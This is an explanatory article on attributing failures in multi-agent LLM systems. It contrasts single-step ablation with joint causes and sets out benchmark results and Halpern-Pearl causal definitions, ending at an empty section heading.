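# Joint causes of failure in multi-agent LLM systems: what removing one step at a time misses

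## What does it mean to trace a multi-agent failure to a step?

In a multi-agent LLM system, several agents, each driven by a large language model (LLM), divide a task and exchange messages until one of them delivers a result. Failure attribution means identifying which agents and which steps caused a failed run. Developers need it to know what to repair, but doing it by hand requires reading long records of conversations, web searches and tool outputs. The usual test is to change one step, let the run continue and see whether the failure goes away. This works well when one step made the difference, but several steps can also cause a failure jointly, in two opposite ways. In a conjunctive failure, all the faults are needed, so repairing any one of them prevents the failure. In an overdetermined failure, each fault is enough on its own, so a developer has to repair them all.

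Suppose a user asks a system of four agents for the combined population of two towns at the 2020 census. A planner writes a brief for two solvers but omits the year. Solver A looks up the first town and reports a figure from 2010. Solver B looks up the second and happens to report the one from 2020. An aggregator adds the two figures, and the user receives a wrong total.

A step is one recorded message, decision or tool call by one agent. This run has four steps if each solver's search and report count together as one step. The trajectory is the ordered record of the steps in a run. An intervention is a deliberate change to a step, after which the run continues. Replay means running the system again from a recorded point, usually after an intervention, and each such run is a rollout. Single-step removal, also called leave-one-out or single-step ablation, changes one step and leaves the rest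 as recorded.

Whether a step seems to have caused a failure can depend on whether the later steps are kept as recorded or rerun. Suppose a developer adds the missing year to the planner's brief. If the developer keeps every later message as recorded, solver A's figure from 2010 remains, the total is still wrong, and the brief seems to have played no part. If the developer reruns the solvers with the new brief, solver A will probably look up the right year and the run will succeed.

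### Four ways to change a step

Deleting a step shows whether the run would have failed without it. This works well for a step that added something harmful, such as a reviewer's mistaken objection to a sound answer. It works poorly for solver A's report, because deleting the report leaves the aggregator with only one figure, and it will produce a wrong total again for a different reason.

Replacing the step with a correct message tests whether good work at that point would have rescued the run, which is usually what a developer wants to know. But someone has to write the correct message, and it may contain information the agent could not have known. For example, replacing the aggregator's answer with the true total rescues the run, even though the aggregator added its figures correctly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a method for reading failure logs, has the judging model check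 whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point.

A third option is to redraw the step by giving the same model the same context and having it write the message again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. Redrawing distinguishes an occasional error from one the model usually makes in that context. If nine out of ten redraws of solver A's report again give a figure from 2010, the failure rate hardly changes, even though the report is wrong and a correct one would have prevented the failure.

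Finally, a developer can replace the agent's model but keep its role the same, to test whether the original model was capable enough. The new model normally takes over all of the agent's remaining steps too, so the result is evidence about the agent more than about any single step.

A step can also leave behind more than a message. If solver A had saved its figure in a shared file, correcting only the message would leave the file wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such a test pairs a corrected history with an environment that still contains the error, which the system would not have met in practice. To show the size of the effect, they cite ChainSWE, a benchmark of coding agents, in which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a repository reset to its correct state and 36.5% when they inherited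 the repository as it stood.

### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark, gives the definition that most of the field now uses. Z(τ) is 1 if the trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success, and τ(i,t) is the trajectory that results from correcting the mistake that agent i made at step t. The mistake is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, that is, if this correction alone turns failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark takes the earliest as the cause.

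In the census example, the planner's brief and solver A's report are both decisive, provided that the solvers act again on the corrected brief. The rule labels only the planner's error at step 1, so the label omits solver A's part in the failure. The rule also needs at least one decisive error to choose from, and the definition doesn't guarantee that one exists. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) acknowledges this by defining a decisive step only "whenever" the set of rescuing corrections is nonempty. That set could be empty if the brief had named the year and both solvers had ignored it, because correcting either report alone would still leave the total wrong.

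How often the set is empty again depends on how the later steps are treated. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this is read broadly to include repairing later mistakes, the first serious mistake in almost any run would qualify as decisive. *Who Broke the System?* has the same agents continue under the same policies from the corrected step, so they can make mistakes again, and some failures therefore have no decisive error.

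Methods built on the benchmark inherit its assumption. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude that most attribution methods still assume a single cause with a single effect. The decisive step is also not the only step that could be called the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead records the origin, the earliest step at which the run's state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step, and both labels can be correct.

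### The Who&When benchmark and its scores

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and nobody planted the faults in them. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and each of these contributes one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic tasks for AI assistants. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gives average run lengths of 8.7 steps for the algorithm-generated subset and 51.6 for the hand-crafted one.

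Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs. For each run they had to name one responsible agent and one step, even though Zhang and colleagues report that in many runs several agents made mistakes. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion. They judged what a correction would have done without replaying the runs. Some papers, including *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), question whether one label per failure is enough.

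Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having a language model find the labelled step. In the all-at-once method, the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it flags as a mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining log contains the mistake, until one step is left. With GPT-4o as the judge, the all-at-once method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the step-by-step method found the exact step in 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. All three figures are averages over the two subsets, with and without the correct answer to the question in the prompt.

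Later methods have beaten those scores. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best-known of them, CHIEF. A log lists steps in sequence, but the steps depend on one another in ways that this order doesn't show, so CHIEF first turns the log into a graph of subtasks, agents and the data that pass between steps. A language model then describes what a correct result for each subtask would have to look like. CHIEF works backwards from subtask to agent to step, looking for departures from that description. Finally, it discards steps that only passed on an earlier error and errors that a later step corrected.

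*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA. This method also traces how errors spread, and it adds a check for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact labelled step.

| Method | Hand-crafted, answer given | Hand-crafted, no answer | Algorithm-generated, answer given | Algorithm-generated, no answer |
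|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.16% | 4.16% | 19.06% | 19.06% |
| Step-by-step (Zhang and colleagues) | 7.02% | 8.77% | 25.51% | 15.31% |
| CHIEF (Wang and colleagues) | 29.31% | 29.31% | 52.00% | 45.60% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | not reported | 32.76% | not reported | 50.00% |

DeFA, by Deng and colleagues, probably has the highest score on the two subsets combined. It found the right step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%. CHIEF's scores with the answer given average about 45% when weighted by the number of runs, but it used a different base model. The base model matters a good deal. When Deng and colleagues reran the plain binary search of 2025 on three newer models, it scored 31.5 to 37.5%, compared with 6.9 to 24.0% on GPT-4o, depending on the subset and the prompt. Luo and colleagues also claim a small gain over ten earlier methods while using far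 fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but those ten don't include DeFA or EMFA.

Long runs remain hard. On those of 33 to 130 steps DeFA found the labelled step in only 17.2% of cases.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with planted faults. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers injected one error into each of a set of successful single- and multi-agent runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. DeFA reached 80.3% on a sample of 300 text runs, and even the all-at-once method reached about 70%. Correcting the one planted error is enough to repair any of these failures, since the run had succeeded without it. High scores on this benchmark are therefore no evidence that a method can handle joint causes of either kind.

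### Reading the log or running the system again

CHIEF, EMFA and DeFA all read the log. Their definition of a decisive error depends on what would happen after a correction, but a language model estimates that outcome without any correction being made. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this about their own verification stage and add that the human labellers worked the same way. A high score on Who&When therefore means agreement with expert judgement, and the experts may be wrong about what a correction would have achieved.

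Other methods run the system, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several. DoVer edits a plan or a message at a saved checkpoint and resumes the run. CausalFlow replaces a step, then executes the later steps where it can and predicts the rest. REFLECT inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and runs the agent again, with placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step as controls. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses replay to score diagnoses. It credits a diagnosis if the replacement it leads to makes the replayed run succeed, regardless of the human label. The credited step does not have to be the earliest cause.

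FAMAS reruns the whole task many times and compares which steps appear in failed and successful runs, a technique from software debugging. It doesn't deliberately change any particular step, so the comparison yields a correlation. Wang and colleagues list its step accuracy as 41.38% on the hand-crafted runs, well above CHIEF's 29.31%, but only 23.81% on the short algorithm-generated runs. FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens per hand-crafted run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF.

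Replay can also mislead if the restored system differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this without a language model, using a fixed sequence of actions and tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each five times and compared how the runs continued. The restored copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the fault, because they always agreed. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

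### A measure for sets of steps

To study several steps together, it helps to assign a number to every combination of steps. For a set S of steps from a failed run, let v(S) be the probability of failure when we keep the steps in S as they were and correct or redraw the others.

Consider only the two solvers' reports, A and B, with correction as the intervention, and suppose that the aggregator makes its own error in one run out of ten. With both reports as recorded, the total is wrong, so v({A, B}) = 1. Correcting only A gives v({B}) = 0.1. Correcting only B changes nothing, because B was already right, so v({A}) = 1. Correcting both gives v(∅) = 0.1, where ∅ is the empty set. Single-step removal compares v({A, B}) with v({B}) and v({A}), and it correctly picks out A. It never measures v(∅). That does no harm here, but if solver B had also reported an old figure, v({A}) and v({B}) would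 both be 1, and only v(∅) would show that correcting the reports could prevent the failure.

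## Which joint failures does removing one step miss, and which does it count twice?

In one version of the census example, solver A reports a figure from 2010. The aggregator has instructions to check the year of every figure and replace old ones, but it skips the check. The total is wrong only because both errors occurred, so the failure is conjunctive. In another version, both solvers report figures from 2010 and no agent is assigned to check them. Either old figure alone would make the total wrong, so the failure is overdetermined.

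We label the two faults A and B in each version and assume that corrections always work and nothing else goes wrong. The table gives v for every combination, where 1 means certain failure and 0 means certain success.

| Faults left uncorrected | Conjunctive failure | Overdetermined failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, v(∅) | 0 | 0 |
| Only A, v({A}) | 0 | 1 |
| Only B, v({B}) | 0 | 1 |
| Both, v({A, B}) | 1 | 1 |

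In both columns the two faults together raise the probability of failure from 0 to 1, so their total effect is 1. Single-step removal measures the effect of A as v({A, B}) − v({B}) and the effect of B as v({A, B}) − v({A}). Both differences are 1 in the conjunctive failure, so they sum to 2, and both are 0 in the overdetermined failure.

### Counting a conjunctive failure twice

Both measurements of 1 are correct, since either repair alone would have prevented the failure. The mistake is to add the effects as if they were shares of the failure. If the old figure and the skipped check occur together in 10 runs out of 100, repairing solver A prevents 10 failures and so does repairing the check, but repairing both prevents the same 10.

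*Causal Agent Replay* describes the same double count for interventions that redraw a step. The effects then usually sum to less than 2, because a redrawn step can go wrong again. The paper's test uses a synthetic program that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The paper gives the total effect as 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies that a redrawn step goes wrong with probability q = 0.3. Redrawing one step while the other stays wrong lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects sum to 1.4, well above the true total of 0.91. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the paper validates its method only on two synthetic models of this sort, so the double count here follows from arithmetic and is not a finding about real agents.

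Two effects of 1 do show that the steps are connected, because their total effect cannot exceed 1, but they don't show how. In the original census example, correcting either the planner's brief or solver A's report rescues the run if the solvers act again. Both effects are again 1, but here one mistake produced the other. *ReplayRCA* describes a similar case in which an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, and repairing either step can work.

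This difference affects what a developer should fix, because repairing the planner's brief also removes solver A's error. If the developer repairs only the aggregator's check, solver A stays as unreliable as before, and the wrong total will return the next time the check fails.

One way to separate the two cases is to correct the earlier error and see whether the later one disappears. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) run this kind of test on failed runs with several labelled errors, some of which trigger others and some of which only occur alongside them. They rewrite the step with the earlier error, let the agent continue reasoning, and have a language model judge whether the later error is still present. Because they average the results over many runs, the test can show that one category of error tends to produce another, but not what happened in a particular run. They also keep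 all tool outputs as recorded, which could hide an influence that passes through a tool. For example, solver A would read the corrected brief but receive the old search result again.

### Adding one fault to a clean run

The opposite test adds one fault to a run without faults. It measures the effect of A as v({A}) − v(∅). With the values in the truth table, this test misses the joint failure that removal counts twice, and counts twice the one that removal misses.

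| Test | Conjunctive: A, B, sum | Overdetermined: A, B, sum |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one fault from the failed run | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Add one fault to a clean run | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 |

Adding, like removal, works less cleanly in the synthetic program with q = 0.3. Holding one step wrong while redrawing the other gives a failure probability of 0.3, against 0.09 when both are redrawn, so each step has an effect of 0.21. The sum, 0.42, is now too small, because holding both steps wrong raises the failure probability by 0.91. The Shapley value, discussed in a later section, averages over both situations.

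In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the same asymmetry for a technique that copies a neural network's internal activations from one run into another. Denoising copies clean activations into a run on a corrupted prompt, which corresponds to correcting a step in a failed run. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run, which corresponds to adding a fault.

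Their example is a hypothetical circuit in which two components feed a third. In an AND circuit, the output is right only if both components are right. Denoising one alone changes nothing, because the other is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the output. In an OR circuit, one working component is enough, so denoising either one restores the output and noising one alone changes nothing. They name the gates by what success requires, so their AND circuit corresponds to an overdetermined failure and their OR circuit to a conjunctive one. The same logic applies to agents, although the example involves parts of a single network.

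A developer may also correct faults one after another and keep each correction in place. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applies this procedure to an AND gate. Correcting the first component has no visible effect, so the search marks it as irrelevant but leaves it corrected. Correcting the second component then restores the output, so the search marks only the second as relevant. In the overdetermined census failure, a developer using this procedure would attribute the whole failure to whichever of solvers A and B was corrected second.

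Running both tests distinguishes the two kinds of joint failure. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses noising and denoising to classify connections in a network. It assigns a connection that only noising finds to an AND gate and one that only denoising finds to an OR gate. In a third kind, the ADDER gate, each input makes its own contribution. For agents, a fault that has an effect only when removed points to a conjunctive failure, and one that has an effect only when inserted points to an overdetermined failure. If both tests show the same effect, the fault probably acts on its own.

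The answer also depends on how the outcome is scored. Suppose both solvers report old figures, and solver A's is 300 people too low and solver B's is 500 too low. If the total is scored as right or wrong, it stays wrong after either correction alone, so single-step removal finds nothing. If it is scored by the size of the error, correcting solver A reduces the error by 300 and correcting solver B reduces it by 500, which accounts for the full error of 800. Single-step removal can therefore detect an overdetermined failure when the task has a finer measure than right or wrong.

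Adding faults requires a clean run, and a developer with a failed run usually doesn't have one for the same task. To build one, the developer would have to correct every fault, including those not yet found. Benchmark makers can more easily start from a successful run. Who&When Pro starts from successful runs and plants one error in each, so it would never include two faults that do harm only together, because neither alone would make a successful run fail.

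### Four wrong votes out of five

Some failures are missed by both tests. Suppose five solvers answer a yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answers, and an aggregator reports the majority answer. Solvers 1 to 4 are wrong and solver 5 is right. This is a threshold failure, because the reported answer is wrong whenever at least three votes are wrong. For a subset S of the four wrong votes, v(S) = 1 if S contains three or four votes, and v(S) = 0 if it contains two or fewer.

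Correcting one vote leaves three wrong votes against two right ones, so the majority is still wrong. Correcting any two gives three right votes and restores success. Two votes can be chosen from four in six ways, so the failure has six minimal repair sets: {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. Correcting three votes also works, but a set of three is not minimal because any two of its members are enough.

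Removing any one of the wrong votes has an effect of 0, and so does adding one wrong vote to a run with five right ones. The failure isn't strictly overdetermined, since no single vote is enough to cause it, and it isn't conjunctive, since it doesn't need all four wrong votes.

The result changes abruptly with the number of wrong votes.

| Wrong votes out of five | Removal effect of each | Sum of removal effects | Minimal repair sets |
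|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 sets of one vote |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 sets of two votes |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 sets of three votes |

When three votes are wrong, the failure is conjunctive (it needs all three), so single-step removal counts it three times. With a fourth wrong vote, the wrong answer still wins after any one vote is removed, so every removal effect falls to 0. A developer who uses removal effects to measure how harmful each step was would then conclude that none of the votes mattered.

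This arithmetic assumes that correcting one vote doesn't change the others. If the solvers discussed the question before voting, one corrected solver might persuade another, so a single correction could be enough.

### When a later agent repeats the error

Removing a step can also miss a fault when it is the only one in the recorded run. Suppose that solver A reports the figure from 2010, solver B is right, and the aggregator is allowed to look up any figure it lacks. A developer removes solver A's report and reruns the aggregator, which searches for the town, finds the same outdated page and produces the same wrong total. The measured effect of solver A's report is therefore 0, although the wrong figure in the recorded run came from that report.

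In the overdetermined version, Solver B's old figure was already in the log, so a search over pairs of recorded steps would find it. The aggregator's error appears only in the replay, so the developer has to read the new run as well as its outcome. If the developer replaces the report with the right figure instead of removing it, the aggregator has no gap to fill and the run succeeds.

Neural networks contain similar backups. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. Heimersheim and Nanda describe heads that become active when researchers disable the head that normally does the job, which makes the disabled head seem less important than it was. They cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% visible. If the aggregator repeated solver A's error in seven of ten replays without the report, deleting it would likewise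 show an effect of 0.3.

There is some evidence that language-model agents undo corrections. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved the state of tasks just after agents had made errors of their own, then let other models continue from there. In one control condition, the researchers' software corrected the error before the agent resumed, and the agents undid that correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. The study tested single agents, not multi-agent systems. The rate of repeated errors could also be lower, because an agent can undo a correction without making the original mistake again.

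In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of failing runs by 45.2 percentage points when it chose a correction after reading the finished run, but by only 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run. In 81% of its interventions during the run, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of redoing the action it was about to take. The paper's explanation for the smaller gain, which it doesn't test separately, is that the later decision stayed with the agent, which could make the same mistake again.

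### Joint faults or joint repairs

The literature uses "joint" for both kinds of failure. *Causal Agent Replay* uses "AND-failure" for a failure that occurs only when two steps both go wrong. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, calls two faults "conjunctive" if they are harmless alone but harmful together. Both terms refer to the faults a failure needs, and both mean a conjunctive failure.

In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) present a search method called Graph-Constrained Joint Replay. They name their cases after the repairs needed for success, so "and" and "or" swap when the same cases are described by the faults that cause failure. In a "Joint-AND" case, both messages must be repaired, so with two faults, either fault alone is enough for failure. In an "Alternative-OR" case, repairing either message is enough, so the failure needs both faults.

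| | Both faults needed for failure | Either fault enough for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Term used here | conjunctive | overdetermined |
| *Causal Agent Replay* | AND-failure | no separate term |
| Sharma | conjunctive | overdetermined |
| Li and colleagues | Alternative-OR | Joint-AND |
| Minimal repair sets | {A} and {B} | {A, B} |
| Effects under single removal | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

When there are more than two faults, two of them may need to be repaired together even if neither could cause the failure alone. In the voting example, votes 1 and 2 form a minimal repair set. Correcting both prevents the failure, but correcting only one does not, even though a single wrong vote could not have caused it.

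Single-step removal therefore cannot find the joint causes of overdetermined failures, or of threshold failures with more faults than the threshold requires. All the effects are 0, so the results don't show where to look. This is what Li and colleagues mean when they write that single-event replay "misses jointly necessary repairs". In conjunctive failures, single removal does find every member of the joint cause, but it doesn't divide the effect fairly among them or distinguish two independent faults from an error and its consequence.

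Some real runs still fail after every one-step correction that has been tried. In *ReplayRCA*, 13 language models each proposed one replacement action for each of 62 failed runs of single agents, and 5 of the runs did not succeed in any continuation. *ReplayRCA* suggests that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which would fit an overdetermined or a threshold failure. But nobody planted or confirmed the mistakes in these runs, and the models may have missed a correction that would have worked.

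### A test with planted joint causes

Sharma's CausalLoss-Fin directly tests both kinds of joint failure, because the causes are known in advance. It tests programs that handle problem payments for a merchant, such as a payment that has not yet come through. Each program reads four systems, including a payment processor and a bank feed, and takes actions such as waiting, shipping the goods or closing the case. The messages that update these systems can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. CausalLoss-Fin measures failure by the money the merchant loses compared with using a reference program that knows when the payment will be resolved.

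The programs follow fixed rules, and the same settings always produce the same run. Repairing a message means delivering it as it should have arrived and running the same program again. The repaired run differs from the original only in that message and its consequences. The faulty messages come from the infrastructure rather than an agent, but the logic of single-step removal with correction is the same.

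For each test case with infrastructure faults, Sharma started from a payment that the program handled without loss, added chosen faults and checked that a loss appeared. The 545 cases, which he calls episodes, fall into four groups:

- 169 single episodes, in which one fault causes the loss
- 126 conjunctive episodes, in which two faults cause a loss together but neither does alone
- 70 overdetermined episodes, in which either of two faults is enough
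- 180 agent episodes, in which the program makes a costly decision and no infrastructure fault is to blame

Each episode also contains distractors, which are faults that do no harm even when the planted ones are present. They are necessary because, in an earlier version without them, a rule that named the earliest message scored 100%, as the schedule contained nothing else to name.

Sharma compared seven methods. One simple rule picks the program's last irreversible action as the cause, and another picks the earliest late or missing message. Agent-only intervention changes the program's decisions but never the messages. Single-fault repair corrects one message at a time, and joint greedy ranks messages and decisions together by their individual effects. Of the remaining two, one searches for a smallest set of messages to repair and the other calculates Shapley values. Later sections explain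 both. The table gives the share of episodes in which each method's top-ranked answer identified the planted cause.

| Method | Single | Conjunctive | Overdetermined | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Earliest late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% |
| Agent-only intervention | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Single-fault repair | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Joint greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
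| Smallest repair set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scores of single-fault repair follow from the truth tables. In conjunctive episodes each repair removes the loss, and in overdetermined ones no single repair removes any of it. Even the crude rule of blaming the earliest late or missing message does better in overdetermined episodes, because it picks a planted fault about half the time. Repairing the faults that single-fault repair identified removed 82.4% of the loss caused by infrastructure, while repairing the smallest sets removed all of it.

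Agent-only intervention scores 0% on every infrastructure episode for a different reason. It cannot change messages, so it cannot identify one as the cause. Sharma built it to match the scope of methods such as *Causal Agent Replay*, but stresses that it does not reproduce any of them and that its scores do not measure their performance.

The perfect score on conjunctive episodes does not reflect the double count, because it is based only on the top-ranked cause. In one worked example, a merchant lost $28 because a message that a payment had settled never reached the processor and messages in the bank feed arrived in the wrong order. Neither fault would have caused the loss alone, and repairing either one prevents it. Repairing one fault at a time therefore attributes $28 to each, or $56 in all. The Shapley value attributes $14 to each of these two faults and nothing to the other five in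 the run.

Sharma also measured how often the effects of single repairs fail to add up to the total effect. This happened in 27.8% (95% confidence interval 23.3 to 32.3%) of 320 episodes with infrastructure loss, which were drawn from 219 tasks and are not the 545 planted episodes. In 5.6% of the 320 (3.1 to 8.7%), no single repair had any effect, although repairing everything did reduce the loss. Removing one step at a time misses these cases completely. In the rest of the 27.8%, at least one single repair had an effect, but the effects did not add up to the total.

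Faults can also interact before they reach the program. When Sharma switched on reordering by itself, it never seemed to change anything. When he removed it from the full mixture of faults, he found that it accounted for a fifth of the deliveries that had moved. Messages can swap places only if they arrive close together, and the delays bunched them up. Adding reordering to a clean schedule therefore missed an effect that removing it from the faulty schedule revealed, as one would expect when an effect needs both conditions.

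Some faults help. One of the three programs ships the goods at the first sign of payment, and a missing message occasionally kept it from shipping too early. Infrastructure faults reduced this program's losses on balance across its unplanted runs. Repairing a helpful fault makes the outcome worse, so its effect is negative. A list of single effects can then understate the damage from the harmful faults.

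Sharma did not test a language model or a team of agents. Exact replay allows every planted cause to be verified, but a language model may respond differently each time to the same repaired message. The sizes of the four groups are a design choice, and the figures of 27.8% and 5.6% depend on how the benchmark generates its faults. Sharma warns against reading them as rates for systems in use.

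## What is the cause when no single step made the difference?

In law, the standard test of causation is whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Single-step removal applies this but-for test to one step of a run and has the same weakness. When solvers A and B both report old figures, neither error passes the test, so the failure seems to have no cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses the same problem with a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. Neither event passes the test because either would have been enough, yet few people would conclude that the fire had no cause.

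The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test identifies causes in such cases. As Du and Chen (2026) summarise it in *Audita*, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Given that the aggregator adds whatever it receives, solver A's old figure is sufficient for a wrong total. Solver B's old figure forms a second sufficient set, so both errors are causes. In the conjunctive version, solver A's old figure and the aggregator's skipped check are both necessary elements of a single sufficient set, so both are causes there too.

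To apply the test, we need a model of how the steps affect each other, so that we can tell which sets of steps would have been sufficient. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, turned the NESS idea into a formal definition and gave conditions under which it agrees with the better-known definition he developed with Judea Pearl.

### Two definitions of an actual cause

An actual cause is the cause of one particular event, not a general rule such as "smoking causes cancer". Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), define it with variables and equations. In the census example, let A and B be 1 if the corresponding fault is present, and let F be 1 if the total is wrong. The equation is F = min(A, B) in the conjunctive failure and F = max(A, B) in the overdetermined one. If we change one variable, the equations give the new values of all the variables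 that depend on it.

The definition has three conditions. First, the candidate cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, the outcome must depend on the candidate, though the exact sense of "depend" differs between versions of the definition. Third, the candidate must be minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. If dropping a cigarette is enough to start a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing is not a cause of the fire.

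In the 2005 version, we may change other variables to values they did not have before applying the but-for test. If solver B had reported the right figure, the total would have depended on solver A's figure, so solver A's error passes the test. To limit these imagined changes, the definition also requires that, with solver A's error in place, the failure still occurs when we make any part of the changes, even if we also return any of the remaining variables to their recorded values. Both solvers' errors meet these conditions, so both are causes.

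In the 2015 version, Halpern allows other variables only to be held at the values they actually had. A set of variables X with values x is a cause of outcome φ if there are alternative values x′ and a set W with actual values w such that

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

In words, φ does not occur if we change X to x′ and hold W at w. Solver B's figure was in fact old, so if we hold it fixed, the total is wrong whatever solver A reports. Only changing both figures prevents the failure, so the pair {A, B} is the cause and each error is only part of it.

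In the conjunctive failure, each fault passes the but-for test on its own. Halpern proves that a fault that passes this test is a cause under all versions of the definition. The table also includes the vote in which four of five solvers are wrong.

| | Conjunctive | Overdetermined | Four wrong votes out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient sets (NESS) | {A, B} | {A} and {B} | 4 sets of three votes |
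| Causes, 2005 definition | A and B, separately | A and B, separately | each of the 4 wrong votes |
| Causes, 2015 definition | A and B, separately | {A, B} together | 6 sets of two votes |

Halpern acknowledges that some people would rather call the match and the lightning causes in their own right. But his newer definition distinguishes the two kinds of joint failure, and in this example it still includes both errors as parts of the cause.

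The last row of the table lists the minimal repair sets. Du and Chen prove that causes under the 2015 definition are minimal repair sets whenever adding a fault never improves the outcome. A repair must break every sufficient set to prevent the failure, so it must include at least one member of each. In the vote, each sufficient set contains three of the four wrong votes, so repairing any two votes breaks every set. The proof does not cover runs where a fault helps, such as those in Sharma's benchmark where missing messages kept a program from shipping too early.

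In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) connect the 2015 definition to what agents could have done. They translate a causal model into a game and prove, for models without feedback loops, that a group's choices cause an outcome only if the group had a strategy to prevent it while the other agents followed the model. Solvers A and B had such a strategy together, but neither had one alone. The result involves no experiments with agents.

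### Objections and replies

A well-known problem for the but-for test is a backup cause that never takes effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws have the same role. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit it, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the cause.

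The census run in which the aggregator would have repeated solver A's error works the same way. Deleting solver A's report triggers a search that did not happen in the recorded run. If we delete the report but hold fixed that the aggregator did not search, that wrong total cannot arise, so the report is a cause of it. One may object that an aggregator with a missing figure would normally search. Chockler and Halpern raise the same worry about the bottle in *Responsibility and Blame* (2018, first published in 2004), because the test requires Billy's accurate throw to miss.

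Other objections concern the imagined changes that the 2005 definition permits. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, only the 17 voters for A are causes of the victory. But if the ballot also lists a candidate C, who receives no votes, the voters for B become causes too. This is because the definition lets us imagine eight of A's voters switching to C, which leaves A ahead of C by 9 to 8. If one of B's voters then also switched to C, the result would be a tie. Similarly, when agents vote, a solver that gave the right answer could become a cause of the wrong answer winning, merely because a third answer was possible. The 2015 definition avoids this because it does not allow the eight imagined switches.

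Neither definition handles every case. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink, and an assassin poisons the drink only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If the poison is held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote. The bodyguard's act is therefore a cause of survival under every version, even though it also led to the poisoning. Halpern responds by excluding scenarios that are less normal than what happened, such as the assassin using poison when there is no antidote. To apply this to language-model agents, someone would have to decide what counts as normal.

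The verdict also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the model of the overdetermined census run has separate variables for "only A's figure was old", "only B's figure was old" and "both were old", and the total is wrong if any of them is true. If we keep the first two false, as they were, and correct solver A's figure, the third becomes false and the total is right, so solver A's error is a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a strength, because someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the failure came about. *Causes and Explanations* already states that causal claims hold only relative to a model, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that this makes judgments of actual causation subjective. So two developers could reach different verdicts on the same log without either making a mistake.

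Halpern does not claim to have found the right definition of causation, and he sees no convincing way to prove that any definition is right. He argues for the newer one on the grounds that it is simpler and gives sensible answers in more of the standard examples.

### Degrees of responsibility

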